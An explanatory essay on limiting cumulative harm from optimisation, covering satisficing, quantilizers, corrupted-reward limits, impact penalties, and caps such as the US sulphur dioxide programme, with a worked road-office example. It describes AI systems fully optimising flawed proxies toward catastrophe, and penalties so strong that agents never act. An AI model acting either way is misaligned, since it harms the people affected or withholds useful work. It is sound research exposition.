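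People disagree about what a good city is, and one group's ideal city, built thoroughly enough, might be horrible for everyone else. Boundaries such as property, privacy and free speech let people with different ideals live side by side without first agreeing on what to maximise. Most of these boundaries need an authority to enforce them, and that authority can itself become dangerous. Encryption is a partial exception, since it can keep a message private even from a powerful government. Boundaries may also need to change as technology does, so making them permanent would be risky too.

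### Searching less

In 1956 the social scientist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer over £300,000. Simon was mainly describing how people with limited time and information make decisions, but satisficing can also limit harm, because an optimiser that has reached its target has no reason to sacrifice other things to exceed it.

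To limit cumulative harm, a satisficing target has to apply to the whole programme rather than to each decision. An office that approved any road widening saving at least a minute would be satisficing each time, but it could still widen every road in the city. A target for the city's average commute would let the office stop, at least until new traffic pushed the average up again. Satisficing also doesn't rule out a harmful option if it is the first to meet the target.

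Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market and whose objective gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts with actions that people might ordinarily take, ranks them by how well they meet the objective, and picks one at random from some top fraction.

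Suppose human planners are equally likely to draw up any of 10,000 plans, and the plan with the highest score would be a disaster.

- A maximiser always chooses the disaster.
- A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent chooses it one time in 100.
- A planner who picks from the whole list chooses it one time in 10,000.

More generally, picking at random from the top 1 per cent of plans makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary planning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar limit for an agent that picks at random among states with high observed rewards, as long as few of those rewards are false.

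This is useful protection against a rare disaster in a single choice, but less useful against cumulative harm. If the quantilizer chose from a fresh list 400 times, and each list contained one disaster, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of choosing at least one disaster. The limit is also weak against common, minor side effects. If ordinary plans cut down two trees on average, the limit would allow up to 200.

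Somebody also has to choose the fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that narrowing it will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, going from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent would raise the chance of disaster from one in 100 to one in ten. A manager who saw only better scores would be tempted to narrow the fraction further.

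*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more general argument for restraint. In its model, an agent chooses among policies that would look equally good to someone who knew nothing about the particular world or the designer's goals. The agent can favour policies that score well on a proxy for those goals, but it is penalised for moving away from an even mix. The paper proves that, however little information people can put into the proxy, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better on average than the even mix. Fully optimising such a proxy can end in catastrophe, so the best amount of optimisation lies between none and full.

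This result assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the mix differ in their true value. It proves that a good setting exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain would be. The result about catastrophe needs further assumptions, including, in its basic form, that learning how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other. Real preferences usually have more of a pattern, since someone who dislikes losing one park will probably dislike losing another. The paper also considers groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, and argues that such grouping may not make a safe objective much easier to specify.

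AI developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to an earlier version. Both methods also limit how useful the model can become.

### Limiting the total

Unlike the remedies above, a cap always requires keeping a running total, because it limits how much all actions together may use or damage.

To reduce acid rain, the US Congress in 1990 capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and divided the total into allowances, which companies could trade or save for later. In a 2013 review, the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported that power stations' emissions fell 36 per cent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004. Coal-fired generation rose 25 per cent over the same period.

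Cheaper rail freight was already making low-sulphur coal more attractive, so the cap probably caused only part of the fall in emissions. It also limited the national total without controlling where the pollution fell. Still, its estimated benefits were large, and most of them came from people breathing fewer fine particles, although Congress had mainly been worried about lakes and forests.

Caps have also helped some fisheries. Christopher Costello and colleagues examined more than 11,000 fisheries in a 2008 study in *Science*. Those that gave each fisher a fixed share of a limited total catch were about half as likely as the others to have collapsed by 2003. But only 121 fisheries used such shares, and they may have been better run in other ways. Fishers who own a share also have a reason to look after the stock, so the study can't separate the effect of the limit from that of ownership.

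Governments can cap their own rules in a similar way. In 2001 British Columbia set out to cut its regulatory requirements by a third within three years, and it cut them by more than that. A cap like this makes officials consider the total burden of their rules, perhaps for the first time. It does not limit the harm that the rules were meant to prevent. While British Columbia was counting its requirements, it had no limit on the total effect of thousands of permits on the land around the Blueberry River First Nations.

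Expiry dates make somebody defend an old decision. Colorado passed a law in 1976 to close certain state agencies unless legislators voted to renew them, and about three dozen states adopted similar laws within a few years. Roughly a third of those states later repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of time, and legislators renewed most of the agencies anyway.

Expiry dates can also lead legislators to repeat the mistake of judging each decision alone. If the four food inspections in the earlier example expired in different years, legislators might assume each time that the other three would remain. It would be better for related rules to expire together, so that legislators have to consider what the whole set achieves.

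How well a cap works depends on what it counts and who sets it. A limit on felled trees won't reduce noise, and companies may respond to a limit on one pollutant by releasing another. If politicians set a limit far above current use, it may have no effect for years.

### The harm done by caution

All of these remedies prevent some good actions along with the bad ones. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments, an agent with a penalty strength above 1 never reached its goal, because the penalty for finishing was always larger than the reward. Lindner and colleagues note that it may be hard to find a penalty strong enough to prevent harm but weak enough to let the agent act. They add that penalties can discourage helpful side effects. An agent that discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air should use it, but a penalty for changing the world would give it a reason not to.

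The effects of vetoes also accumulate, like those of the steps in a benefit application. If twenty public bodies could each veto a housing scheme, and each wrongly refused one good scheme in twenty, independently of the others, only about 36 per cent of good schemes would be approved.

Refusing to act can also cause diffuse and cumulative harm. If a council rejected a block of twenty flats to protect a view, the effect on rents across the city would be too small to notice. But 500 such decisions would leave the city with 10,000 fewer homes. The people who would have lived in them may never know about the decisions, so they are unlikely to object.

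Doing nothing is a poor baseline for some jobs. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving on a motorway, where taking no action would probably cause a crash. A bad baseline can also excuse other harm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if the car would crash by default, the system would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Similarly, an agency can make almost any plan look like an improvement by comparing it with a neglected hospital or a collapsing bridge.

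### Remedies for the road office

Suppose the road office could widen 100 roads, and each widening would save travel time worth £3 million. The first widening does £100,000 of damage to trees, quiet and pavements, the second does £200,000, and so on up to £10 million for the hundredth. The office counts only travel time, so it widens every road. The city gains £300 million and loses £505 million. Stopping at 30 widenings would have given the city the largest net gain, £43.5 million.

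| What the council does | Roads widened | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the office alone | 100 | −£205 million |
| Bans widening | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a measure that captures half the damage | 59 | 0 |
| Checks every twentieth widening and stops if it did more harm than good | 40 | £38 million |
| Charges the office £1 million per widening | 100 | −£205 million |
| Charges the office £4 million per widening | 0 | 0 |
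| Protects half the roads | 50 | £22.5 million |
| Stops the office once it has saved £60 million of travel time | 20 | £39 million |
| Allows 25 widenings in total | 25 | £42.5 million |

If the office measures only half the damage, it avoids a large loss but gets none of the possible gain. A fixed charge would stop either every widening or none, because each one saves the same amount of time. A charge that rose with the damage would stop the office at the right point, but someone would have to measure the damage accurately. A quantilizer might change the order in which the office widened the roads, but the office would still widen them all.

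The reviews would work much less well if the council compared the city only with its starting point, because it would then continue to 60 widenings and lose £3 million.

The cap does best here partly because 25 happens to be close to the right number. But the council wouldn't need to be very precise. Any cap from 20 to 39 would gain at least £39 million, though a cap of 70 would lose £38.5 million. A cap that is too low forgoes some of the possible gain but can't leave the city worse off than before, so an unsure council should probably start low and raise the cap if the damage turns out to be small.

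That advice assumes that leaving a road alone does no harm. If some roads have dangerous junctions, a low cap could lead to deaths, and the council would want to make exceptions for safety. The office would then have a reason to describe ordinary widenings as safety work. The council could instead count safety schemes towards the cap and vote on whether to raise it when the office reaches it. Each vote would take time, and some urgent repairs might have to wait, but councillors would have to look at the total before allowing more work.
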